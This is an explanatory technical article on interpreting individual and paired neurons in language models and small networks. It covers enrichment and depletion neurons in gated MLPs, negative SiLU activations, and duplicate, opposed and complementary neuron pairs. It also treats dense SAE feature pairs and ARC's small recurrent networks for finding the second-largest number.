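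Three vectors have three cosines between them, but one sign is redundant. Reversing both w and v reverses the activation and the vector it multiplies, so the neuron's contribution stays the same. The reversal also flips the sign of cos(g, v), which therefore carries no information by itself. Gerstner and Schütze use the sign of cos(w, v) and the size of cos(g, v), and count a cosine as different from zero if its size exceeds 0.5. That gives six classes:

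| | v also lies along the gate weights | v does not lie along the gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| cos(w, v) positive | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| cos(w, v) negative | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| cos(w, v) near zero | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

In the example above, g = (1, 0) gives enrichment and g = (0, 1) gives conditional enrichment. A proportional-change neuron adds or subtracts the direction its gate detects, by an amount that depends on something else. An orthogonal-output neuron writes a direction that neither of its input vectors detects.

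### What the weights look like in 12 models

Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in 12 gated models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, the median of cos(w, v) is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write to a direction they read, rising to about 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Fewer neurons in the later layers write to a direction they read, and many of those that do are depletion or proportional-change neurons.

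Changing the 0.5 threshold would change these proportions but not the underlying pattern. In a space of about 3,000 dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors typically has an absolute value of about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to arise by chance. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted all the neurons, they found no cluster at zero. Many neurons below the threshold belong to the same cluster as the enrichment neurons, which is centred on a positive cosine.

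A neuron's gate and value weights often partly detect the same concept, even though g and w are nearly at right angles in most neurons. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1), so both can partly detect a concept represented by (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. If both input vectors were (1, 0), the activation would be clearly positive over half of the plane. With one vector along each axis, it is clearly positive only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive, so the neuron detects the concept more precisely.

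One double-checking neuron in OLMo-7B, classified as conditional depletion, checks in two ways that "these" is not yet a likely next token and also detects predictions such as "today" and "nowadays". When it detects them, it promotes "these", presumably because "these days" would fit. The neuron is in one of the last layers, and the researchers chose neurons because they were likely to be interpretable.

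The layer trend resembles the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed. Enrichment would fit the stage at which a model elaborates on what it is processing, and depletion would fit the final stage, when the model discards information that is no longer needed. Gerstner and Schütze present this as a hypothesis and leave the ablations that could test it to future work. The trend may not hold for older architectures, since in GPT-2, which has no gates, neurons with negative cosines appear mostly in the earlier layers.

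### Splitting a neuron's weights into separate meanings

A cosine describes the geometry of a neuron without identifying the concept involved, and the vocabulary projection of a typical neuron mixes several concepts. ROTATE, the method by which Avrahamy and colleagues split weight vectors into vocabulary channels, applies to output weights as well as input weights. It searches for directions with high kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the standardised scores:

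kurtosis = average of ((zᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in z. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one token out of a hundred scores 10 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is about 98.

Avrahamy and colleagues first checked that neurons known to promote a single concept have high kurtosis. Other researchers had identified such neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B and shown that ablating them damages the model's knowledge of the concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

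Maximising kurtosis alone could lead the search to a direction that has nothing to do with the neuron. ROTATE therefore minimises a sum of two terms, in which c is the candidate channel:

−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of cU) + 1 − cos(c, v)

The first term favours a sharp set of words, the second penalises distance from the neuron's weights, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Two simpler ways of splitting the weights did no better than chance in Gemma-2-2B. One of them repeatedly removed the top tokens from the projection.

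To check that a channel carries its own words, the researchers subtracted the component along that channel from the output weight vector v. They then inserted the altered vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it receives, and counted how often the output contained one of the channel's top 50 tokens. Removing the channel reduced this frequency by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel of the same neuron increased it by 14 to 24% on average, with large variation between cases. The meanings in v are therefore largely separable, although this test decodes the weight vector and does not measure how the model's predictions change on ordinary text.

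On the input side, ROTATE's advantage over activation-based descriptions depends on how active the neuron is. A language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a neuron was active on a given text. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions won 63 to 69% of comparisons against a strong method based on the most activating passages. On the top 100 texts, they had almost no advantage over a different method that combines activating passages with vocabulary projections.

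Avrahamy and colleagues write one description for a neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones. Some neurons need more than two descriptions.

### Four combinations of signs

The gate sum g · x and the value sum w · x can each be positive or negative. When the gate sum is negative, the gate is "closed", but SiLU still returns a small negative value. Its output falls to −0.28 when the input is about −1.3, then rises towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A closed gate therefore lets through a small activation with its sign reversed, so an enrichment neuron slightly weakens the direction it normally strengthens.

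Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a tool that treats the four sign combinations separately. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens, counted how often each combination occurred for every neuron, and kept the strongest examples of each. One neuron in the final layer has output weights close to the vector for "again", while its gate and value weights both point in roughly the opposite direction. These weights make it a depletion neuron. Since the gate and value weights are similar, the two sums should usually have the same sign.

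The data contradict this. In 67.7% of cases the gate sum is positive and the value sum negative, and the strongest examples come before words such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". Both sums are negative in only 17.34% of cases, but these are the interpretable ones. They often occur where "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once". The stream already contains some of the "again" direction there, so both sums are negative. The closed gate returns a small negative number, and multiplying it by the negative value sum gives a positive result. The neuron therefore enriches the "again" direction, although judging by its weights it should deplete it.

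These activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's extremes elsewhere are 3.48 and −5.12, so a tool that records only the strongest activations would miss them. In GLUScope's data, cos(w, v) also has a strong negative correlation with how often a neuron's gate is open, so the gates of neurons whose weights most suggest enrichment tend to be closed more often than those of other neurons.

### Switching off the negative side

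Ablation can test whether such small values matter. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, replaced negative values with zero just before the nonlinearity and left positive values unchanged. They did this only in the roughly 1% of neurons in each layer whose weighted sums are distributed least like a bell curve. Such neurons tend to respond very differently to similar inputs.

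Zeroing the negative side of 2% of neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as did zeroing 5% in Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to random neurons did far less damage. As a stricter control, the researchers zeroed the negative side of the most ordinary neurons until perplexity rose as much as it had with the chosen 1%. This took about 50% of neurons in Mistral, 35 to 40% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

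They then tested grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is correct. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers altered the chosen 1%, but changed little under either control, even though the stricter control had worsened perplexity just as much. In Llama, the extra errors were concentrated on determiners, auxiliaries, particles and punctuation. Early layers mattered most. Altering only the first four raised the error rate by 20% on words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negative or similar context.

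One neuron in Pythia 1.4B suggests how negative values can separate similar inputs. Of the ten pairs of similar inputs that it separated most, eight received two negative values of different size, and one pair involved the words "for" and "the". If two tokens give weighted sums of −1.3 and −6, ReLU turns both into zero, but SiLU gives −0.28 and −0.015, preserving a difference that later layers could use. Llama relies on such pairs less than Pythia does, but removing the negative side does more damage in the Llama layers that use them more.

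The negative side also has a more general effect. Earlier researchers had found that adjacent layers tend to write in opposing directions, and proposed that each layer selectively removes unsuitable features written by the previous one. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer a simpler explanation at the level of neurons. In the middle layers of ten gated models, 53–91% of neurons have output weights that point at least slightly in the same direction as their value weights, and 62–83% of gates are closed at any one token. When its gate is closed, each of these neurons subtracts a little of what it reads. Together, these neurons account for most or all of the amount by which an MLP reduces what the previous layer wrote.

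The next MLP reduced the previous layer's contribution less than it reduced the same layer's contribution from a different token, which suggests that selective rejection is not the cause. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its activation function. The average cosine between adjacent layers' contributions rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training without that change.

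Removing the negative side in this way raised the loss by only 0.165 nats. Kong and colleagues doubled perplexity by altering 2% of neurons, which is a loss increase of 0.69 nats. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a trained network depends heavily on these negative values and can learn to do without most of them if training continues.

### What the weights leave out

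A token's high score in a vocabulary projection may serve no purpose. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so a neuron cannot set each token's score independently. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines this problem in a one-layer transformer, which has no later layers to complicate the analysis. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model counteract this weight, so it hardly affects the predictions, and its small effect makes them worse. The researchers rewrote the whole model as direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Deleting the 70% of these weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Both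 helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. These were not weights of single neurons, but a neuron's output weights pass through the same kind of bottleneck.

A low score can also be misleading. Some neurons in the final layer, called entropy neurons, write mostly in directions that U maps to nearly zero, so they score low. Their output still increases the norm of the stream, which causes the final rescaling to shrink everything else in it. This brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident.

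In deeper networks, the main limitation is that z describes only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan estimate that the next gated MLP cancels, on average, 15 to 46% of a direction added to the stream, but amplifies between a fifth and a third of individual directions. Later layers can also use a neuron's output in computations unrelated to the words in its projection. Weights can suggest such connections but don't show how much they matter. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the 100 GPT-2 neurons most strongly coupled by weight to the attention heads that continue repeated sequences reduced the model's benefit from repetition by less than 1%.

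## Pairs of neurons that compute something together

"Neuron pairing" has no single accepted meaning. Here, a pair means two neurons in the same layer that are easier to explain together than apart. Both neurons receive the same input and their outputs are added, so a line or two of algebra is often enough to work out what the pair computes. The simplest cases are duplicates, opposed pairs and complementary pairs.

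### Duplicates

Two ReLU neurons are duplicates if they have the same input weights and bias. They then have the same activation a on every input. If their output weights are v₁ and v₂, their combined output is av₁ + av₂ = a(v₁ + v₂), so a single neuron with the same input weights and bias and with output weights v₁ + v₂ could replace them.

Duplicate neurons can have different weights, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number doesn't change the network's function. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) calls this neuron rescaling. Suppose neuron A has input weights (3, 4) and output weights (1, 0), while neuron B has input weights (6, 8) and output weights (0.5, 1), and neither has a bias. Halving B's input weights and doubling its output weights gives (3, 4)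 and (1, 2), so we can merge the two into one neuron with input weights (3, 4) and output weights (2, 2). On the input (1, 0), A writes (3, 0) and B writes (3, 6), for a total of (6, 6). The merged neuron has activation 3 and also writes (6, 6).

Trained neurons are rarely exact duplicates, so anyone who wants to merge them needs an estimate of the damage. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, derived one from the weights alone. Suppose we delete neuron j and add its output weight to that of neuron i. The output then changes by vⱼ times the difference between the two activations. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the squared change is at most vⱼ² · |wᵢ − wⱼ|² · |x|². The size of the input x is the same for every pair and can be left out, which gives the pair score

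s(i, j) = (average of vⱼ²) × |wᵢ − wⱼ|²

where the average covers all the units that neuron j writes to, and w includes the bias. The pair with the lowest score is the first to merge.

The score depends on which neuron we delete. Let neuron i have input weights (1, 0) and output weight 2, and let neuron j have input weights (0.8, 0.6) and output weight 0.5. The squared distance between their input weights is 0.4, so deleting j scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 and deleting i scores 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. On the input (1, 2), merging j into i changes the output by 0.5. The squared change is 0.25, which is within the bound of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for this input.

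Srinivas and Babu tested the score on a network that recognises handwritten digits and has a layer of 500 neurons.

| Neurons removed | By pair score | Smallest weights first | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 420 | 98.35% | 96.50% | 91.37% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

The full network had an accuracy of 99.06%. In a smaller network that filtered spam, deleting neurons without adding their output weights to the remaining neurons made the method break down completely. Deleting a neuron and merging it are therefore very different tests of whether the network needs it. Still, the digit task is easy, and most of these neurons were probably similar rather than identical. *RED++* (2021), a later pruning method, uses a distance threshold for merging and merges only identical neurons when the threshold is zero.

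Training can push neurons towards duplication. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) describes how neurons in the same layer tend to form groups with similar outputs. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) follows a network of 200 ReLU neurons trained to fit four data points. The network fitted the points early, while the neurons' directions were still widely spread. Much later, after the neurons' amplitudes had almost stopped changing, the neurons within each of two groups converged towards a common direction at a roughly exponential rate. Language model training usually ends long before the models fit their data this closely, so they may not reach that stage.

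### Opposed pairs

Let z = w · x + b. One neuron of an opposed pair computes ReLU(z), and the other, with input weights −w and bias −b, computes ReLU(−z). Each looks like half a rule, but the pair is a simple function:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|

| z | ReLU(z) | ReLU(−z) | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The output weights determine which identity applies. If they are v and −v, the pair passes z on as though there were no nonlinearity. If both are v, the pair writes the size of z and drops its sign. With any other output weights v₁ and v₂, it does some of each:

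z · (v₁ − v₂)/2 + |z| · (v₁ + v₂)/2

For example, v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 2) give z · (1, −1) + |z| · (1, 1). At z = 3 this is (3, −3) + (3, 3) = (6, 0), which is what the first neuron writes alone.

The identity f(z) − f(−z) = z also holds exactly for SiLU and for GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses. At z = 2, SiLU gives 1.76 for the neuron that receives z and −0.24 for the one that receives −z. The difference is 2, but the sum is 1.52, which only approximates |z|. In a gated model, if two neurons have opposite gate weights g and −g, the same value weights w, and output weights v and −v, their outputs add up to (g · x)(w · x)v, so the pair multiplies g · x by w · x.

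A single ReLU neuron loses every negative value of z, which is why two are used to pass it on. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, found signs that image classifiers learn opposed pairs for this reason. For each filter in AlexNet, an influential early classifier, they took the filter in the same layer with the most negative cosine similarity to it. In the first layer, these cosines were centred well below zero, whereas for random filters they were only slightly negative. The gap shrank in deeper layers.

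Shang and colleagues then trained networks in which every filter outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). With half as many filters and half the parameters, the average error fell from 10.20% to 9.44% on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and from 38.52% to 36.20% on the harder CIFAR-100. Opposed filters no longer formed in these networks, which is good evidence that ordinary networks learn them to make up for what ReLU discards. Transformers have less need for this because the residual stream carries z past the layer.

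The same relationship can occur in larger sets of neurons. Take three ReLU neurons with equal output weights whose weighted sums are p, q and −p − q. Reversing the signs of all three sums leaves the total output unchanged. When p = 2 and q = 1, for example, the original neurons give 2 + 1 + 0 and the reversed ones give 0 + 0 + 3. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that two sums of ReLU neurons, neither of which contains duplicates, differ by a linear function only if the neurons in one are the sign-reversed neurons of the other. No two of the three neurons above are opposed, so a search for pairs would miss them. The example also makes descriptions of single neurons less reliable, because a neuron that is active when p is positive could be active when p is negative in another network that computes exactly the same function.

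### Complementary pairs

A complementary pair divides the range of one quantity between two neurons. In the simplest case, both neurons read z with the same sign but have different thresholds, and their output weights are opposite:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

The result is 0 when z is negative, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is greater than 1. For z = 0.4 the pair gives 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and for z = 5 it gives 5 − 4 = 1. Studied alone, the second neuron looks like a detector of large values that counteracts the first, but in the pair it keeps the output from rising above 1.

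Two neurons that respond to opposite signs of z can also both output zero over a range of values. The sum ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(−z − 1) is zero when z is between −1 and 1 and grows as z moves outside that range in either direction, so the pair measures how unusual z is. For example, the sum is 2 at both z = 3 and z = −3. In a recurrent network, which reuses the same neurons at every time step, two neurons can also work together as a memory.

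### How to search for pairs

These identities suggest a search that starts with the weights and leaves the slow experiments until last.

1. Rescale every ReLU neuron so that its input weights have length 1, and adjust its bias and output weights to match.
2. Compute the cosine between the input weights of every two neurons in the layer. A value near 1 suggests duplicates if the biases match and a complementary pair if they differ. A value near −1 suggests an opposed pair.
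3. Run the network on ordinary data and correlate the activations of the candidates.
4. Compare the candidates' connections to all other neurons, both earlier and later.
5. Ablate each neuron alone, then both together, and compare the results with what the formula for the pair predicts.

Step 1 needs some care in other architectures. We cannot rescale SiLU and GELU neurons exactly, so we can merge two of them exactly only if their input weights have the same length as well as the same direction. In a gated neuron, we can rescale only the value weights, and the factor can be negative. Two gated neurons with the same gate weights and opposite value weights are therefore duplicates, not an opposed pair.

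The cosines in step 2 are hard to interpret without knowing what cosines random vectors would have. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) made precise the common claim that random vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B. But researchers search for the most extreme pairs, and one layer of that model has 11,008 neurons, which form about 61 million pairs. The largest cosine among that many random pairs would be around 0.09. In a toy network with two inputs, about 14% of random pairs have a cosine below −0.9. Trained weights also aren't random, and a component that all the neurons share can raise every cosine in a layer, so researchers should also compare a candidate pair with the layer's other pairs.

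Two neurons can respond differently even when their cosine is well above chance. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.9, the second still has a component of length 0.44 at right angles to the first. An input that is strong in that direction can activate one neuron and not the other. Step 4 is a search for such inputs. The connection from an earlier neuron is the dot product of its output weights with the later neuron's input weights. In an exact opposed pair, every incoming connection of one neuron is the negative of the other's. In a pair that is not exact, the connections that break this pattern indicate where the two neurons differ. The output weights show whether the pair computes z, |z| or a mixture.

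Correlating activations in step 3 works well for duplicates but can miss opposed pairs. If z follows a bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) is only about −0.47. The correlation is close to zero if both neurons are rarely active. Comparing the weighted sums before ReLU works better, because their correlation is exactly −1.

Step 5 should give a different result for each kind of pair:

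| Pair | Ablating one neuron | Ablating both |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Weakens the effect wherever the pair is active | Removes it |
| Opposed pair | Changes the output only when z has one particular sign | Changes the output for both signs |
| Complementary pair with a limit | Removes the limit, or leaves only a negative contribution at large z | Removes the measurement of z altogether |

A further test for duplicates is to delete one neuron, add its output weights to the other's, and check that the output stays the same. In an exact opposed pair of ReLU neurons, on any input, one neuron outputs zero, so the interaction term is always zero and cannot reveal the pair. Zero-ablation results for such a pair therefore have to be broken down by the sign of z.

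### Opposed neurons in an image classifier

Two researchers found an especially clear case when they solved a public challenge to reverse-engineer a small image classifier. Its creator had trained it to sort images of handwritten digits into two classes by a secret rule, and it classified 95.58% of test images correctly. The challenge supplied the network, the images and a few hints, including an image of a "1".

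The last hidden layer has 200 neurons. When the researchers reduced its activations to two dimensions, the images formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along both arms. The researchers then generated the input that most activates each neuron. Many of these inputs looked like a "1", and many others like a "1" with black and white reversed. They counted 48 neurons that detect the "1", 31 that detect its inverse and 121 that do nothing useful.

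The proposed rule uses a number s, the dot product of the picture with the hint image after subtracting 0.5 from each of the hint's pixels. The rule assigns class 0 when s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and class 1 otherwise. Equivalently, it assigns class 1 when |s + 12,533.5| is at least 4,771.5. This is the formula of an opposed pair with a gap, carried out by two groups of neurons. A researcher who looked at only one group would find only half of the rule. The rule matches 96.2% of the network's answers.

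Testing it by ablation was harder than expected because the detectors of the inverse "1" push the output towards class 0 even when they have detected nothing. Setting them to zero removed this push and moved almost every image into class 1. The researchers therefore replaced each activation with its lowest value on the dataset. On images closer to the inverse "1", ablating its detectors reduced performance to chance, while ablating the "1" detectors had almost no effect. On images closer to the "1", the results were reversed.

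In a stricter test, they replaced every neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should be equivalent under their hypothesis. The network still gave its original answer for 93–94% of images. This supports the division into two groups and a remainder. It does not show that each neuron in one group has its own partner in the other, and a complete one-to-one match is impossible because one group has 48 neurons and the other has 31.

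### Related neurons in GPT-2

Language models contain many neurons that resemble each other, but exact pairs are much harder to find. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They often found several neurons that respond to the same word or word fragment, mostly in the first two layers, and counted 105 neurons that respond to the beginning-of-text marker.

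However, very few of these neurons have nearly the same weights. Some that respond to "an" react differently to it as a separate word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "Gigantism". Merging them would lose these distinctions. Gurnee and colleagues think near-duplicates may share a frequent feature but differ on rarer ones, or may compute the same feature with independent errors that partly average out.

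They also suggest that weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, might favour spreading a computation over several neurons. For ReLU neurons, this effect disappears once we allow for rescaling. A neuron whose input and output weights both have length 2 has a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. Two identical neurons can replace it if their input and output weights all have length √2. Each then has a penalty of 4, so the total is again 8. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, for which rescaling is only approximate, so weight decay could still have some effect.

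The best-known opposite neurons in GPT-2 are in different layers, so they do not fit the same-layer definition. One is an entropy neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, which makes the model less confident, and the other is in the layer before and makes it more confident. Their output weights have a cosine of −0.886, but this does not mean that they read opposite inputs. The late layers also contain prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens, such as years. The suppression neurons are more active when the next token is a year, so both types can be active at once, unlike the two neurons in an opposed pair.

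Gurnee and colleagues warn that near-duplicates, like neurons that cancel each other, can make the ablation of a single neuron misleading.

### Opposite pairs of SAE features

The clearest evidence of opposite pairs in language models comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Most SAE features are rarely active, but dense features are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that dense features tend to come in pairs that read and write nearly opposite directions. They compared each feature with every other feature, multiplied the cosine similarity of the two features' input weights by that of their output weights, and kept the highest product as the feature's score. Two cosines of −0.95, for example, give a score of about 0.90. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical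 features would score just as high, but the researchers checked the cosines and found that the high scores came from opposite features.

These are learned features, not neurons of the language model. Each represents a direction in the residual stream, and thousands of the model's neurons may contribute to that direction, so the result is not evidence that those neurons form opposed pairs.

The SAE's design probably explains the pairing. Its features can't have negative activations, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions, just as AlexNet needs two filters. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out the best solution for an idealised SAE that encodes a single number. When the penalty on activity is small, the best SAE uses one feature for a number that is at its minimum on more than half of the data, and two features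 with opposite directions for any other number. A third feature never helps, even if some of the data form a separate cluster of very high values.

The quantities behind the pairs seem to belong to the language model itself. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than one they trained after removing the same number of ordinary features instead.

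Some pairs make sense only in relation to a particular text. In an article about a casino, one feature of a pair seemed to follow facts about the casino and the other seemed to follow the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one feature or the other and asked a second language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The answer was unclear in about 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. A fixed description of each half of such a pair would be wrong in most texts, even if the two halves are opposites.

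### How common pairs are in large models

This evidence includes no count of same-layer neuron pairs in a model with billions of parameters. The GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues studied have at most 410 million parameters. The redundancy they found does not depend on size alone, since GPT-2 Small has more neurons with similar weights than Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size. Opposed pairs may be rarer in current gated models than in ReLU networks, because one gated neuron can write both positive and negative multiples of its output weights.

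Finding candidate pairs to count would take little computing power. Restricting the search to neurons in the same layer reduces the 62 billion possible pairs in LLaMA-2-7B to about 1.9 billion, and a few matrix multiplications per layer would compute all their cosine similarities without running the model on any text. Confirming that the neurons in each candidate pair work together would take much longer, because each pair needs its own ablations on inputs that activate it.

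## A recurrent network explained neuron by neuron

A network with 16 neurons has only 120 pairs, few enough to ablate every one. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks on this scale. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and each is trained on a simple algorithmic task. The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

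The networks for this task are recurrent. They receive one number at a time and use the same layer of ReLU neurons at every step. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the new number and of all the neurons' activations from the previous step. Three matrices hold all the weights:

new activations = ReLU(W_hh · old activations + W_hi · new number)

logits = W_oh · final activations

W_hi gives each neuron's weight on the new number, and W_hh gives its weights on the old activations. After the last number, W_oh turns the activations into one logit per position, and the position with the highest logit is the network's answer. The activations start at zero, and the neurons have no biases.

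The network has only one layer, so a layer-wise analysis can separate almost nothing, and deleting the layer removes the whole computation. A researcher could compare the layer's activations at different steps, but any explanation of how the network finds its answer has to involve the neurons.

### Two neurons that compare two numbers

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two neurons and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand that is always right. Its three matrices fit in one table, with the neurons labelled A and B:

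| | New number (W_hi) | Old activation of A (W_hh) | Old activation of B (W_hh) | Logit for position 0 (W_oh) | Logit for position 1 (W_oh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

After the first number, A's activation is ReLU(x₀) and B's is ReLU(−x₀). B minus A is therefore always −x₀. At the second step, A adds x₁ to this difference, and B computes the same sum with the opposite sign. The final activations are therefore

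A = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

which makes the two neurons an opposed pair.

On the input (1, 3), the activations after the first step are (1, 0). At the second step, A's weighted sum is −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 and B's is 1 − 0 − 3 = −2, so the final activations are (2, 0). The logits are 2 and −2, and the network correctly outputs position 0. On (3, 1), the activations go from (3, 0) to (0, 2), the logits are −2 and 2, and the network outputs position 1.

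The formulas also predict what ablation must do, without an experiment. Suppose we set A to zero at the last step only. On (3, 1) nothing changes, because A was already zero. On (1, 3) both neurons are now zero, so both logits are zero and the network has no preference. If it then guesses at random, the accuracy on random pairs of numbers is as follows:

| Set to zero at the last step | x₁ is larger | x₀ is larger | Accuracy |
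|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | Correct | 100% |
| A | Tie | Correct | 75% |
| B | Correct | Tie | 75% |
| A and B | Tie | Tie | 50% |

The tie-breaking rule greatly affects how important each neuron looks. A program that always picks the first position in a tie would give 100% accuracy without A and 50% without B, so A would look useless and B essential, even though the two neurons are mirror images of each other.

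The step at which we ablate matters too. If we set A to zero at both steps, the network also fails on (3, 1), because A held the 3 after the first step. B's weighted sum is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the result is a tie. With A ablated at both steps, B is active only when x₁ is below both x₀ and zero. For numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, that happens 37.5% of the time. The network guesses on the other 62.5%, so its accuracy is about 69%. By symmetry, ablating B at both steps gives the same accuracy.

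As a result, the interaction term also depends on when the neurons are ablated. With ablation at the last step, the separate effects are −25 points each and the joint effect is −50, so the interaction term is zero, as it always is for an exact opposed pair. Ablating at every step changes the separate effects to −31.25 points each but leaves the joint effect at −50, so the interaction term becomes +12.5. Each neuron has a different function at each of the two steps, and its function at the second step depends on what both neurons stored earlier.

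### What training finds

The trained two-neuron network is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. Its weights look different from the hand-built ones until we rescale each neuron so that its weight on the new number is +1 or −1, which leaves the function unchanged. All ten weights then have the same signs as in the table. Their sizes differ, but ARC shows that this matters very little.

Without biases, the difference between the two logits is a weighted difference of x₀ and x₁ within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of these, it's enough to know which coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line where x₀ equals x₁, and there the coefficients must be almost equal, or the network would confuse numbers that are close together. They agree to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculates an error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000, which is very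 close to the measured rate.

This approach soon becomes difficult. The next network ARC describes has four neurons and 32 parameters, receives three numbers, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC found approximate symmetries among its weights, which reduced the number of regions to check, and used the result to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network but is less sure than it is with the smaller one.

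### A pair that remembers the maximum

ARC has not managed to fully explain a recurrent network with 16 neurons and 432 parameters. The network receives ten numbers and finds the second-largest 95.3% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 10% of the time. Each neuron is either active or silent at each of the ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Most never occur, but checking the rest one at a time is still infeasible. ARC instead looked for small groups of neurons that receive little input from the others.

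Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. After rescaling, and after rounding their weights to the nearest whole number, they follow two simple rules:

new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(new number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

The activations of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. At each step, neuron 2 copies the previous sum, which is the old maximum. Neuron 4 outputs the amount by which the new number exceeds the old maximum, or zero if the new number is smaller, so the two activations add up to the new maximum.

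The last columns of this table show what the rules predict if we set one of the neurons to zero at every step. We derived these predictions from the rounded weights, not from experiments on the trained network.

| New number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum | Sum with neuron 2 ablated | Sum with neuron 4 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
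| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Without neuron 2, the pair cannot store an old maximum. Neuron 4 compares each number only with its own last activation, so it outputs 0.7 for 1.2 and then loses it. If neuron 4 is removed instead, no number enters the memory, and neuron 2 copies zero from step to step.

Ablating either neuron alone lowers the final sum by 1.2, and ablating both also lowers it by 1.2. The interaction term is −1.2 − (−2.4) = +1.2. Neither neuron is a backup for the other, since neither can hold a maximum alone.

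Ablating a neuron at a single step gives still other results. If we set neuron 4 to zero only when 1.2 arrives, the final sum is 0.5, and the network never recovers the lost number. If we set it to zero only when −0.3 arrives, nothing changes.

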